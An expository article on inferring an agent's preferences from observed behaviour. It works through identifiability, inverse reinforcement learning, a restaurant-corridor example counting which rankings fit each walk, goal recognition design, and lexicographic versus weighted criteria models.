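# Inferring preferences from behaviour when several preference rankings fit the same path

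## What it means to infer preferences from a path

Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. People constantly infer each other's preferences, mostly without noticing, and since the 1930s economists, computer scientists and psychologists have built formal methods for doing so. They have all run into the difficulty that quite different preferences can lead to the same behaviour.

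Suppose a street has a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant, all open. Someone who knows the street walks past the Chinese restaurant and eats at the Japanese one. If the choice reflects only taste, this person likes Japanese food best. We can't tell which food they like second best, because they would have taken the same path whether it was Chinese or Mexican. Walking past the Chinese restaurant doesn't show that they like Chinese food least, since it was on the way to their favourite.

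### Paths, policies and the rankings that fit

The observer sees a path, or trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions of one agent in one episode. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. Each s is a state (here, where the person stands and which restaurants are open) and each a is an action, such as walking on or sitting down to eat. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, including states that the path doesn't cover because the person never passed through them, such as one where the Japanese restaurant is shut.

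A reward function assigns a number to each step or outcome according to how much the agent values it, and the agent tries to maximise the total over the whole path. An observer can turn a ranking into a reward function by giving the Japanese meal the highest number, the Chinese meal a lower one and the Mexican meal the lowest. The numbers carry more information than the ranking because they also determine how far the person would walk for a better lunch.

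The planner is the procedure that turns preferences into a policy, mistakes included. Nobody observes a planner directly, so the observer has to assume one. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour needs a model of how the two relate, and that the true relation is very complex for humans. The easiest assumption is a perfect planner, one that always chooses the best available action.

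The compatible set contains every candidate preference model under which the agent would have taken the observed path. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition for reward functions and a perfect planner. A reward function belongs to the set if at least one policy is optimal for it and agrees with the path in every state the path visits. The path does not constrain the policy in other states. The set for a path is therefore at least as large as the set for the full policy behind it, and normally larger. In the street example, where the candidates are the possible rankings, the set has two members. One is the generating ranking, which is the one the person actually had, but an observer cannot tell which it is from the lunch.

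### Rankings of options and rankings of criteria

A preference hierarchy is an order of priority, and the term has two meanings. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) test language models on a version of the three-restaurant problem and use the term for a ranking of options, with Japanese first, Chinese second and Mexican third.

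A preference can also mean a ranking of the criteria someone uses to judge the options. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) defines a lexicographic model as an ordering of some of the variables that describe the options, plus an ordering of the values of each variable. The model compares options on the top variable first and moves to the next only if they tie, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second.

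A person's order of criteria determines their order of options. Suppose the Japanese restaurant has a short queue and high prices, the Chinese one a long queue and low prices, and the Mexican one a long queue and high prices. A person who compares queues first and uses price to break ties goes to the Japanese restaurant. They rank Chinese second, because it and Mexican both have long queues but Chinese has lower prices. A person who compares prices first and uses queues to break ties ranks Chinese first, then Japanese, then Mexican.

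If the observer knows that the person uses only these two criteria, the Japanese lunch does show which cuisine ranks second, because only putting queues before prices explains it. But this is hard to know. A liking for raw fish would also explain the lunch, but would leave Chinese and Mexican food unranked. How much an observer can conclude from a path depends heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers.

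### From actions to probabilities

Real people sometimes fail to take their best option, and a perfect planner cannot accommodate that. The usual repair is the softmax choice rule, which makes better actions exponentially more probable without making them certain. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use it for agents who tend to follow the best policy but do not always do so. For an agent who knows the state, the rule is

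P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, and the sum runs over all actions available in that state. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent takes the best action. If the Japanese meal has a value of 2, the Chinese meal 1 and the Mexican meal 0, then with β = 1 the person eats Japanese on about 67% of days, Chinese on 24% and Mexican on 9%. With β = 3 the Japanese share rises to 95%. With β = 0 the person chooses at random.

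Bayes' rule then converts these probabilities into a verdict on the hypotheses:

P(ranking | path) = P(path | ranking) × P(ranking) / P(path)

The numerator multiplies the likelihood, which is the probability of the path if the ranking were the true one, by the prior, which is the weight of the ranking before the observation. The result on the left is the posterior. An ideal observer is a calculation that applies this rule exactly, given a stated list of hypotheses and a stated model of the agent.

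Swapping the values of the Chinese and Mexican meals, so that Mexican comes second, leaves the probability of a Japanese lunch at 67%. The two Japanese-first rankings therefore have equal likelihoods, and seeing the lunch doesn't change their relative probability. If the observer believes Chinese is more likely to be second, that belief comes from the prior.

### When the data cannot decide

Econometrics has a general definition for this kind of problem. Two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ are observationally equivalent, for a given kind of data, if P(d | h₁) = P(d | h₂) for every possible data set d of that kind. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, call a model identifiable if no two distinct hypotheses in it are equivalent in this sense. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, express the same condition as a mapping in which different parameter values must lead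 to different distributions of the data.

If the data can exclude some alternatives but not others, the truth is partially identifiable, and Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls the remaining hypotheses the identified set. Dufour and Hsiao's entry also covers features of a hypothesis, which are identifiable if all equivalent hypotheses agree on them, even where the data cannot tell those hypotheses apart. For a perfect planner, the favourite restaurant is such a feature, since every hypothesis left in the set ranks Japanese food first.

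The discussion so far concerns what unlimited data could show, which differs from what a single path can show. Tjalling Koopmans, the economist who coined the word "identifiability" in 1949, insisted on this distinction. Basse and Bojinov quote him contrasting the variability of finite samples with the limits on inference "even from an infinite number of observations". Either problem can prevent an observer with a single path from inferring preferences, but more observations of the same kind help only with the first.

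Several rankings can fit the same behaviour because the observer has seen too few choices. If the person follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and the values above, one Japanese lunch cannot distinguish the two Japanese-first rankings, but a hundred lunches very probably will. In those hundred lunches, the observer should expect about 24 Chinese and 9 Mexican if Chinese food ranks second, and the reverse if Mexican food does.

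When choices are noisy, a single lunch is weak evidence even about which cuisine the person ranks first. Someone who ranks Chinese first and Japanese second, with values 2 and 1, eats Japanese on 24% of days. Someone with those two values swapped eats it on 67% of days, so one Japanese lunch favours the second ranking by a little under three to one. Repeated observations help here as well, but more are needed as β falls, and at β = 0 the person's lunches don't depend on their preferences.

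If a diner who likes Japanese food best never makes mistakes and all three restaurants are open every day, every lunch will be Japanese, whichever food the diner ranks second. No number of these lunches can show the observer which of the two possible rankings is right. An error-prone diner would eventually reveal the second choice through mistakes, but this one does not. To learn it, the observer needs to see a day when the Japanese restaurant is closed.

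Amin and Singh call this last kind of failure experimental unidentifiability, and they prove that an observer who can freely choose the environments can eliminate it with a small number of experiments. They call the ambiguity that no experiment can remove representational. It covers reward functions that differ only in their units or by a constant added everywhere, and so produce the same behaviour in every environment. They regard this ambiguity as superficial, which seems fair if the goal is to know a ranking, since neither difference changes the order.

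The street example also shows that identifiability depends on the whole set-up, not just the preferences. The restaurants, the opening hours and the two rankings were the same for both diners. Their planners were the only difference, so that alone explains why the observer could learn which restaurant ranked second only from the diner who makes mistakes. Lewbel makes the general point that identification always requires a model, even in a randomised experiment.

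### Where the question arose

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states, an approach now known as revealed preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest rule in this tradition: X is at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Applied to the street, the rule ranks Japanese food at least as high as each of the others but doesn't compare those two with each other. The rule guarantees a complete ranking only if the observer knows what the agent would choose from every possible menu, and one lunch shows the choice from only one.

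Most work on eliciting preferences deals with single decisions, as AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) notes, whereas inverse reinforcement learning deals with sequences of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward function from behaviour. Russell (1998) introduced the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit that abstract with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function.

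In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and used a heuristic to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. One of their three algorithms works from a finite set of observed paths, which is the situation closest to the street example. The heuristic selects a single reward function, but it may not be the agent's own, so the ambiguity remains.

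Cognitive scientists came to this problem through theory of mind, the human capacity to explain what others do by their beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe a student, Harold, who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been nearly sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway. They call the inference "fundamentally ill-posed" and handle it by inverse planning, which uses Bayes' rule to weigh the mental states that would have led a planning agent to act as observed. Gelpí and colleagues note that, on this approach, theory of mind amounts to inverse reinforcement learning.

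### A hidden ranking, or no ranking

When we speak of a generating ranking, we assume that the person has one, but she may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing among five objects, A to E, who knows that she prefers A to all the others. She doesn't need to decide how B, C, D and E compare, and she may never do so.

The same entry sorts such gaps by how they could close. A gap is uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to fill it, typically because a complete preference was there all along and the person had not reflected on it. It is multiply resolvable if reflection could go either way and nothing yet settles which. And it is irresolvable if the person cannot put the advantages of the options on a common footing at all. Only a uniquely resolvable gap contains a fact about second place for the observer to miss. (A tie is different again: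 someone who likes Chinese and Mexican food equally has a definite preference, which happens to be indifference.)

If the diner has a hidden ranking of all three restaurants, a good answer gives both rankings that fit the path, assigns a weight to each, and adds that the diner's choice on a day when the Japanese restaurant is closed would show which is right. If the diner doesn't rank the other two, "Japanese first, the other two unranked" is a complete answer. Splitting the weight evenly between two full rankings would then be a mistake, because it implies that one of them is true.

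The closed-restaurant test is also less informative, because the diner has to eat something and the choice the observer records may reflect a preference formed only at that moment. According to the encyclopedia entry, some psychologists think people construct their overall preferences when asked about them, and that how the question is put influences the result. Strict followers of Samuelson's 1938 proposal would see less of a problem, since they consider a preference to be only a pattern of choice.

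Some paths cast doubt on the assumption that the agent has a definite ranking. In one case that Gelpí and colleagues examine, the agent walks far enough to see that the Japanese restaurant is open, then turns round and eats at the Chinese one. They conclude that no strong preference hierarchy fits this path and that the agent's preferences may be weak or inconsistent. An observer who considered only firm, complete rankings would have to attribute the same walk to error.

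## How many rankings a single path permits

Gelpí and colleagues built their version of the restaurant problem from a small map and ten short walks. The map is simple enough that a reader can work out by hand which of the six possible rankings fit each walk. The number that fit ranges from zero to six, and it depends as much on which restaurants were closed as on where the person went.

### The corridor

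The walker starts at one end of a corridor of four rooms. The Chinese restaurant is off Room 2, the Mexican off Room 3 and the Japanese off Room 4.

| Room | Leads to | Restaurants in view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 2 | Chinese |
| 2 | Rooms 1 and 3, Chinese restaurant | Chinese, Mexican |
| 3 | Rooms 2 and 4, Mexican restaurant | Chinese, Mexican, Japanese |
| 4 | Room 3, Japanese restaurant | Mexican, Japanese |

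(This numbering follows the list of paths in the appendix to the paper. The prompt that Gelpí and colleagues gave the language models counts the restaurants as rooms too, so Rooms 3 and 4 here are Rooms 4 and 6 there.)

The walker can't tell whether a restaurant is open until it comes into view. Someone who wants Japanese food therefore has to reach Room 3 to find out whether the Japanese restaurant is open. According to the prompt, restaurants are almost always open, and a closed one will not open later.

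Counting rankings requires a rule for how the walker behaves. A simple rule is that she ranks the restaurants without ties, assumes each is open until she sees otherwise, and at each step takes the shortest route towards the highest-ranked one she believes is open, however far away it is. The paper's Bayesian benchmark is similar, but it gives each unseen restaurant a 95% chance of being open and has the agent move to a random room 1% of the time. Because of these random moves, the benchmark never rules a ranking out completely, so it gives each ranking a weight instead of a yes or no.

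### Ten walks, counted

In path 1 the walker goes to Room 2, then to Room 3, then back to Room 2, and the Japanese restaurant is closed. We can't infer her tastes from the first move, since every restaurant lies beyond Room 2. In Room 2 she can see that the Chinese and Mexican restaurants are open, and she assumes that the Japanese one is too. She walks on, so Chinese is not her favourite, which rules out two rankings and leaves four. In Room 3 she sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed. The Mexican restaurant there is open, but she turns back, and the only restaurant in that direction is the Chinese one, so she must prefer Chinese to Mexican. Her favourite is therefore Japanese, and the only ranking that fits the path is Japanese, Chinese, Mexican.

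Path 2 starts the same way, but everything is open and she carries on from Room 3 to Room 4, which leads only to the Japanese restaurant. Japanese is her favourite, and the order of the other two is unknown, so two rankings fit.

The same reasoning gives the other eight. In the table, JCM stands for Japanese first, Chinese second, Mexican third, and so on.

| Path | Moves from Room 1 | Closed | What the moves show | Rankings that fit |
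|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 2 | Japanese | J over C, C over M | 1: JCM |
| 2 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 4 | none | J over C and M | 2: JCM, JMC |
| 3 | Room 2, Room 3, Mexican | none | M over C and J | 2: MCJ, MJC |
| 4 | Room 2, Chinese | none | C over M and J | 2: CJM, CMJ |
| 5 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 4 | Mexican | J over C | 3: JCM, JMC, MJC |
| 6 | Room 2, Chinese | Mexican | C over J | 3: CJM, CMJ, MCJ |
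| 7 | Room 2, Room 3, Mexican | Chinese | M over J | 3: MCJ, MJC, CMJ |
| 8 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 4 | Chinese | J over M | 3: JCM, JMC, CJM |
| 9 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 2 | none | contradiction | 0 |
| 10 | Room 2, Room 3, Room 4 | Chinese, Mexican | nothing | 6: all |

Path 9 is the one path that no strong preference hierarchy explains. The walker leaves Room 2, which implies that she prefers something else to Chinese, but she then turns back even though everything is open, which implies that Chinese is her favourite.

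The counts for each path are derived here from the map and the rule above. They agree with Gelpí and colleagues' report that paths 1 to 8 are each compatible with "between one and three forward models", meaning rankings that would have produced the walk. The paper also describes the ten paths as compatible with ten different sets of hierarchies, and no two rows of the table contain the same set.

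### The same steps with different doors closed

In paths 2, 5, 8 and 10 the walker makes the same three moves, yet the number of rankings that fit is 2, 3, 3 and 6 respectively. In path 2 she passes two open restaurants to reach the Japanese one, which reveals that she prefers Japanese to both alternatives. In path 5 the Mexican restaurant is closed, and she can see this from Room 2, so walking past it reveals nothing about how she ranks Mexican food. She might like it best, so MJC still fits. In path 8 the Chinese restaurant is closed, so she reveals that she prefers Japanese to Mexican but nothing about Chinese. In path 10 only the Japanese restaurant is open, so all six rankings fit, because even someone who ranks Japanese last would go there.

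A path therefore gives evidence only about preferences between options that the agent thought were available. An observer who records the moves but not the closures will take path 10 as strong evidence that the agent likes Japanese food, although it provides none.

The word "thought" matters here, as path 1 shows. The Japanese restaurant was closed throughout that walk, so an observer who considered only the food the walker could have eaten would see just a choice of Chinese over Mexican, which fits three rankings. The observer narrows these to one by noticing that she set off for Room 3 before she could have known about the closure. If she had known, say from a notice at the entrance, no ranking would fit. With Japanese unavailable, only a preference for Mexican would take her past the Chinese restaurant, and she would then have no reason to turn back.

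### More than three options

The counts follow a simple formula. Suppose there are n options in total, the agent believes that m of them are available, and she picks one. Each of those m is the best of the group in an equal share of the n! possible rankings, so the number that fit her choice is

n! / m

With three restaurants, the formula gives 2 rankings when she picks from three, 3 when she picks from two, and 6 when only one is open. When everything is open, m equals n, and the formula reduces to (n − 1)!, the number of ways to order the options she didn't pick. One choice among five open restaurants leaves 24 of 120 rankings, and one choice among ten leaves 362,880.

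One choice from a full menu of n options cuts the list of possible rankings by a factor of n, but many can remain. The observer can narrow the list quickly by removing each favourite in turn. With five restaurants, the list shrinks from 120 rankings to 24, then 6, then 2, then 1, so four choices settle the whole order. An observer who could offer only two restaurants at a time would need at least seven choices, because six either-or answers can distinguish at most 64 rankings.

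Path 1 determines a full ranking because it contains two choices of this kind. The walker chose once when she believed all three were open, and again after learning that her favourite was closed.

### Distance

So far we have assumed that the walker doesn't mind walking, but real people do. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose in *The Naïve Utility Calculus* that even young children expect others to weigh the rewards of an action against its costs. If distance matters to the walker, stopping at the nearest restaurant could mean either that she likes the food or that she is tired.

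Write v for how much she values each meal and c for the cost of each move. From Room 2 the Chinese restaurant is one move away, the Mexican two and the Japanese three. She eats Chinese if

v(Chinese) − c ≥ v(Mexican) − 2c and v(Chinese) − c ≥ v(Japanese) − 3c

If c is large enough, both conditions hold whatever her ranking. An observer who doesn't know how much she dislikes walking therefore has to keep all six rankings for path 4, up from two. Path 3 goes from two rankings to three. She passed the Chinese restaurant to eat Mexican, so she certainly prefers Mexican to Chinese, but she may like Japanese a little better still and have decided it wasn't worth the extra move. Path 2 stays at two, because a dislike of walking can't explain why she went past both of the nearer restaurants, and this makes a longer walk better evidence of her preferences than an early stop.

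If the observer knows the costs and values exactly, distance can even reduce ambiguity. Suppose a first choice is worth 2, a second 1 and a third 0, and each move costs 0.6. In Room 2, a walker who ranks Japanese first and Chinese second expects 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 from the Japanese restaurant and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 from the Chinese one, so she stops for Chinese. If she ranks Mexican second instead, she expects 0.2 from Japanese, −0.2 from Mexican and −0.6 from Chinese, so she goes on to Room 4. Path 2 would then fit only the ranking with Mexican second. But an observer who knew those numbers would probably already know the ranking, so in practice distance mostly adds ambiguity.

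### Unfinished walks

Six of the ten paths stop in the corridor, before the walker has eaten. This doesn't affect which rankings fit the paths above, because the last move in each points towards only one restaurant. If the observer stopped watching sooner, more rankings could fit. In path 2, all six rankings fit when the walker is in Room 2, but only four fit when she reaches Room 3, and only two when she enters Room 4.

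Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding sequences of actions that reach a goal, have a formal version of this count. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) start from a list of possible goals and keep each goal for which some optimal plan is consistent with the observed actions, even if the observations have gaps. In one of their examples, an agent starts in Room A and may be heading for Room C, I or K. The observer sees only two of its moves, from A to B and later from F to G. Optimal routes to I and K include both moves, but no optimal route to C does, so only I and K remain. Ramírez and Geffner point out that their method, like the counts above, filters the candidates without weighting them.

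Their candidates are destinations, however, and a destination gives only part of a ranking. When the walker in path 2 reaches Room 3, she could be heading for either of two restaurants, and each is the favourite in two rankings. Watching her finish the walk shows which restaurant she chose, but not which of the two rankings with that favourite she holds.

### Which observation to make next

After path 2, the observer knows that the walker ranks the Japanese restaurant first. To learn her second choice, the observer needs a day when only that restaurant is closed. On that day the walker will go to Room 3, see the closure, and either enter the Mexican restaurant or turn back for the Chinese one. Closing one of the other two would teach the observer nothing, because the walker would go to the Japanese restaurant again.

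It isn't always best to close something. If the observer knows nothing about the walker, a day with everything open always cuts the six rankings to two. Closing the Japanese restaurant without telling her is more of a gamble:

- She eats Chinese straight away, and two rankings remain.
- She goes to Room 3 and eats Mexican, and three remain, because Mexican may be her favourite or her second choice after Japanese.
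- She goes to Room 3 and turns back, and only one remains.

If all six rankings were equally likely to begin with, an average of about 2.3 remain possible, which is slightly worse than leaving everything open. Closing an option is useful only when it is already known to be the favourite.

Competition authorities want to know where a hospital's patients would go if it were unavailable, because a merger weakens competition most when each hospital is the other's main fallback. Economists usually estimate this from choices that patients made while every hospital was open. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, tested such estimates using four natural disasters that shut six American hospitals, including the New York hospitals that Superstorm Sandy closed in 2012. They fitted eight standard models to records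 from before each disaster and compared the predictions with where patients went after the closures.

All eight models underestimated the most popular fallbacks. For every ten percentage points added to a hospital's actual share of the displaced patients, the shortfall grew by roughly four points. One likely reason is again distance, since patients of the closed hospital may have disliked travelling more than average. The models improved by 20 to 25% when the researchers allowed this dislike to vary between patients in ways the records don't show. The closures also changed more than which hospitals were open. After Sandy, many doctors from one closed hospital, NYU Langone, moved to another, and the models greatly underestimated how many patients went there. Some of those patients may have been following their doctors, in which case their move is weak evidence of how they ranked the hospitals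 beforehand.

### Designing the corridor

An observer who controls the building can rearrange it before anyone walks in. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) study this problem in *Goal Recognition Design*. They ask how much an agent's actions reveal about its goal, and how to change the environment so that those actions reveal it as early as possible.

To measure this, they call a sequence of moves non-distinctive if it could be the beginning of an optimal path to at least two different goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment, wcd for short, is the length of the longest such sequence:

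wcd = max |π|, taken over all non-distinctive sequences π

The score is the largest number of moves an optimal agent can make before an observer knows where it is going, so a lower score is better for the observer. The main example is an airport hall with one entrance and two sets of gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the score is 4. A single barrier directly in front of the entrance forces passengers to turn at once, which lowers the score to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

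Keren and colleagues find the score for a pair of goals by imagining two agents, one heading for each goal, who get a small discount on every step they take together. The discount is too small to justify a detour, so the agents stay together for as long as their best routes allow, and the point where they separate determines the score. With more than two goals, the overall score is the highest score for any pair.

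The restaurant corridor scores 2 because the shortest walks to the Mexican and Japanese restaurants share two moves, to Rooms 2 and 3, before they part. No barrier can improve on this, because each restaurant has only one route and a barrier would block it. Removing actions often fails to help. When Keren and colleagues searched for actions to remove in four sets of test problems, their better method found an improvement in 47% of the problems in one set and in only 9% in another. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, also let the designer open up blocked squares. Here, a door from Room 2 straight to Room 4 would lower the score to 1, because walkers bound for the Japanese and Mexican restaurants would part one move earlier.

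Like the count of rankings, the measure depends on assumptions about the agent. In *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) return to the airport example and allow passengers up to two wasted steps. The score rises from 4 to 6, the single barrier no longer helps, and reducing the score to 0 takes three barriers. People also waste steps in practice. Kasumba and colleagues had 200 people play navigation games on a six-by-six grid, and a model that assumed shortest paths predicted 71% of their moves in the test data, compared with 84% for a model trained on human play. In a second experiment, people's goals were easier to infer on grids redesigned using the trained model than on grids redesigned assuming shortest paths.

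For someone who wants to know a ranking, though, the larger limitation is that these changes only help identify the destination sooner. In a corridor with a score of 0, the observer would know the walker's favourite from her first step, but (n − 1)! rankings would still be possible. The 2014 method also rules out the change that would help most, closing the Japanese restaurant, because Keren and colleagues require that no goal become harder to reach, for the comfort of the people using the building.

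Some later work gives the observer other tools, though not all of them help identify the walker's second choice. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments*, study an observer who can move around to get a better view of the agent. The observer in the corridor already sees every step, so a better view would add nothing. Keren, Xu and colleagues, in *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, let the observer choose which facts to reveal to an agent who doesn't know everything about the environment. On the day the Japanese restaurant is closed, a notice in Room 1 saying so could let the observer learn the second choice one move sooner. A walker whose second choice is Chinese would go straight there from Room 2, while one whose second choice is Mexican would carry on to Room 3.

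The most useful tool for this purpose comes from *Active Goal Recognition Design* (Gall, Ruml and Keren, 2021), which lets the observer change the environment while the agent is moving. Suppose everything is open and the walker has reached Room 4, as in path 2. The observer now knows her favourite and closes the Japanese restaurant in front of her. She has to go back to Room 3, where she either enters the Mexican restaurant or walks past it towards the Chinese one. Her choice gives the observer her full ranking from a single walk.

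## Ranked criteria and weighted trade-offs that fit the same choices

An observer who has learned a walker's full ranking of three restaurants still doesn't know the reasons behind it. The walker may put the Japanese restaurant first because of the food, the prices or the short queue. If a fourth restaurant opens, the old ranking gives no clue about where she would rank it, but knowing how she compares food, prices and queues might.

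Psychologists have several standard models of how people combine such criteria, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses three of them as baseline theories. In Take The Best, a form of lexicographic choice, a person checks one criterion at a time in a fixed order and stops at the first one that separates the options. In tallying, the person counts how many criteria favour each option. In the weighted additive rule, the person gives each criterion a weight and picks the option with the higher total.

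### One choice and four orders

Suppose each meal is near or far, cheap or expensive, and Japanese or Chinese. The observer knows that the diner would rather walk less, pay less and eat Japanese food, other things being equal, but not which of these matters most to her. She picks a near, expensive, Japanese meal over a far, cheap, Chinese one.

The two meals differ on all three criteria, so if she ranks her criteria, her choice depends only on the top one. The top criterion can't be price, because then she would have taken the cheap meal. That leaves four of the six possible orders. The table shows what each of these four predicts for two new pairs of meals.

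| Order of criteria | Near, expensive, Chinese or far, cheap, Chinese | Japanese, 5 minutes away, £60 or Chinese, 6 minutes away, £8 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, price, cuisine | near | Japanese |
| Distance, cuisine, price | near | Japanese |
| Cuisine, distance, price | near | Japanese |
| Cuisine, price, distance | cheap | Japanese |

The four orders disagree about the first pair. They all predict that she will choose the Japanese meal in the second, because it is better on both distance and cuisine, and every order that fits ranks one of those first. But few people would confidently predict that she will pay an extra £52 for it. A ranked order takes account of which meal is nearer but not by how much, so an observer who assumes one can draw strong conclusions from very little evidence.

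The observer also knew beforehand which way the diner leans on each criterion. Without that knowledge, the observer would have 48 hypotheses, since each of the six orders comes with eight combinations of leanings. Half of them fit the first choice, including some in which she puts price first and likes to spend.

### Weights that copy an order

If a meal gets 4 points for being near, 2 for being cheap and 1 for being Japanese, the eight possible meals score from 0 to 7 with no ties. Sorting them by score gives the same order as comparing distance first, then price, then cuisine. The orders match because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights below it (4 > 2 + 1 and 2 > 1), so the lower criteria combined can never outweigh a higher one.

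The same doubling works for any number of yes-or-no criteria. Wilson (2014) notes in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models* that additive scores can reproduce any lexicographic order as long as the number of possible options is finite. So the observer can't tell whether the diner ranks her criteria or adds up points with weights like these, even after seeing her choose between every pair of these eight meals.

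The equivalence holds in one direction only. Weights of 2 for distance, 3 for price and 2 for cuisine also fit the original choice, since the near Japanese meal scores 4 and the cheap one 3. Price is now the heaviest single criterion, although no ranked order with price on top fits. Tallying fits as well, by two criteria to one. The choice tells an observer who allows weights only that

w(distance) + w(cuisine) > w(price)

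If no two meals tie, positive weights can produce twelve different orders of the eight meals. Ranked criteria produce six of the same orders, and in the other six any two criteria together outweigh the third. The diner's choice rules out only the two orders in which price outweighs distance and cuisine combined, so ten remain. An observer who assumed ranked criteria would be left with four.

More choices could show that she makes trade-offs. If she takes a cheap meal over a near one when cuisine is equal, and a cheap meal over a Japanese one when distance is equal, then price outweighs each of the other criteria separately but is outweighed by the two together, which is impossible under a ranked order. No choices among these meals could show that she uses a ranked order instead, because every pattern that fits a ranked order also fits some set of weights.

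### Choices that weights cannot copy

A larger set of options can reveal a strict ranking. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) point out in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* that no single reward function represents a lexicographic order over two criteria that vary continuously, such as exact distance and exact price. If distance ranks first, any fixed weights will fail when the difference in distance is small enough, because a given difference in price will then outweigh it.

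Chance has a similar effect even when there are only a few possible meals. Suppose one street offers a 51% chance of finding a Japanese restaurant open and another offers 50%, but the second street is nearer and cheaper. Someone who puts cuisine strictly first takes the first street. Weights of 4 for cuisine and 2 and 1 for the others favour the second street, because the extra percentage point is worth 0.04 and being nearer and cheaper is worth 3. A larger weight on cuisine would match the strict ranking here, but would fail if the difference in chance were small enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends expected utility theory to agents with strictly ranked objectives who act over many steps, and identifies a condition under which no single reward function can represent their preferences.

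People who ignore small differences can also make choices that no weights explain. Suppose a diner goes to the nearer restaurant if the walks differ by more than ten minutes, and otherwise to the cheaper one. The options are:

- A, 14 minutes away, £10
- B, 8 minutes away, £15
- C, 2 minutes away, £20

She picks A over B and B over C because the walks in each pair differ by only six minutes, but she picks C over A because those walks differ by twelve. No single score can produce all three choices, because they form a cycle. Hüyük and colleagues give a similar numerical example to show that representing some preferences requires two ranked reward functions.

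All these tests take the list of criteria as given. If the observer may invent criteria, any ranking of a few options can be described as lexicographic. For example, asking "Is it Japanese?" and then "Is it Chinese?" produces the ranking "Japanese first, Chinese second, Mexican third". Economists use such lists too, and *The lexicographic method in preference theory* examines preferences built from ordered sets of yes-or-no criteria. A claim that someone ranks her criteria can therefore be tested only after the observer has said which criteria are allowed.

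### Accepting only what every order implies

One response to having four orders left is to conclude only what all four imply. Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, define this as follows. Let Γ be the set of observed preferences, M the set of models the observer considers and φ a further preference. Then

Γ ⊨ φ if every model in M that satisfies Γ also satisfies φ

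After the diner's first choice, this cautious inference gives an answer for the £60 Japanese meal but not for the near and cheap Chinese ones. Wilson (2014) nevertheless calls lexicographic inference "adventurous" because M is so narrow. The observer is cautious about which ranked order is right but assumes that one of them is.

Wilson shows why that assumption matters with an example about hotels. A user prefers a luxury hotel in the city centre without a pool to a medium-quality one outside the centre with a pool. She also prefers a medium hotel in the centre to a luxury one outside it when both have pools. The booking system assumes that a pool never makes a hotel worse. If she ranks her criteria, quality can't come first, because she chose the luxury hotel once and the medium one once. The pool can't come first either, because her first choice was the hotel without one. So location comes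 first, and she should prefer a medium hotel in the centre without a pool to a luxury one outside the centre with a pool.

But weights of 2 for luxury, 3 for the centre and 4 for a pool fit everything she has said, and they give the opposite prediction, by 6 points to 3. An observer who allowed both kinds of model would have to leave this question open.

Checking every order one by one soon becomes impractical, since ten criteria have over 3.6 million orders. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* turns the question into a search for a counterexample, which is an order that fits the observations but makes the conclusion false. The conclusion follows exactly when no such order exists. Wilson's algorithm tries to build a counterexample from the top down. At each step, it looks for a criterion that would make the conclusion false, among those the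 observations permit in the next position. If there isn't one, it adds a permitted criterion on which the two options tie. It never has to backtrack, because a criterion permitted in one position is still permitted further down. The running time grows with the square of the number of criteria and in proportion to the number of observations.

Inference becomes much harder if two criteria can share a level, so that the person adds them together before moving on. Wilson and colleagues prove that it is then coNP-complete, even if no level holds more than two criteria, so no algorithm is fast in every case unless P = NP. Inference stays fast if the observer knows in advance which criteria share a level.

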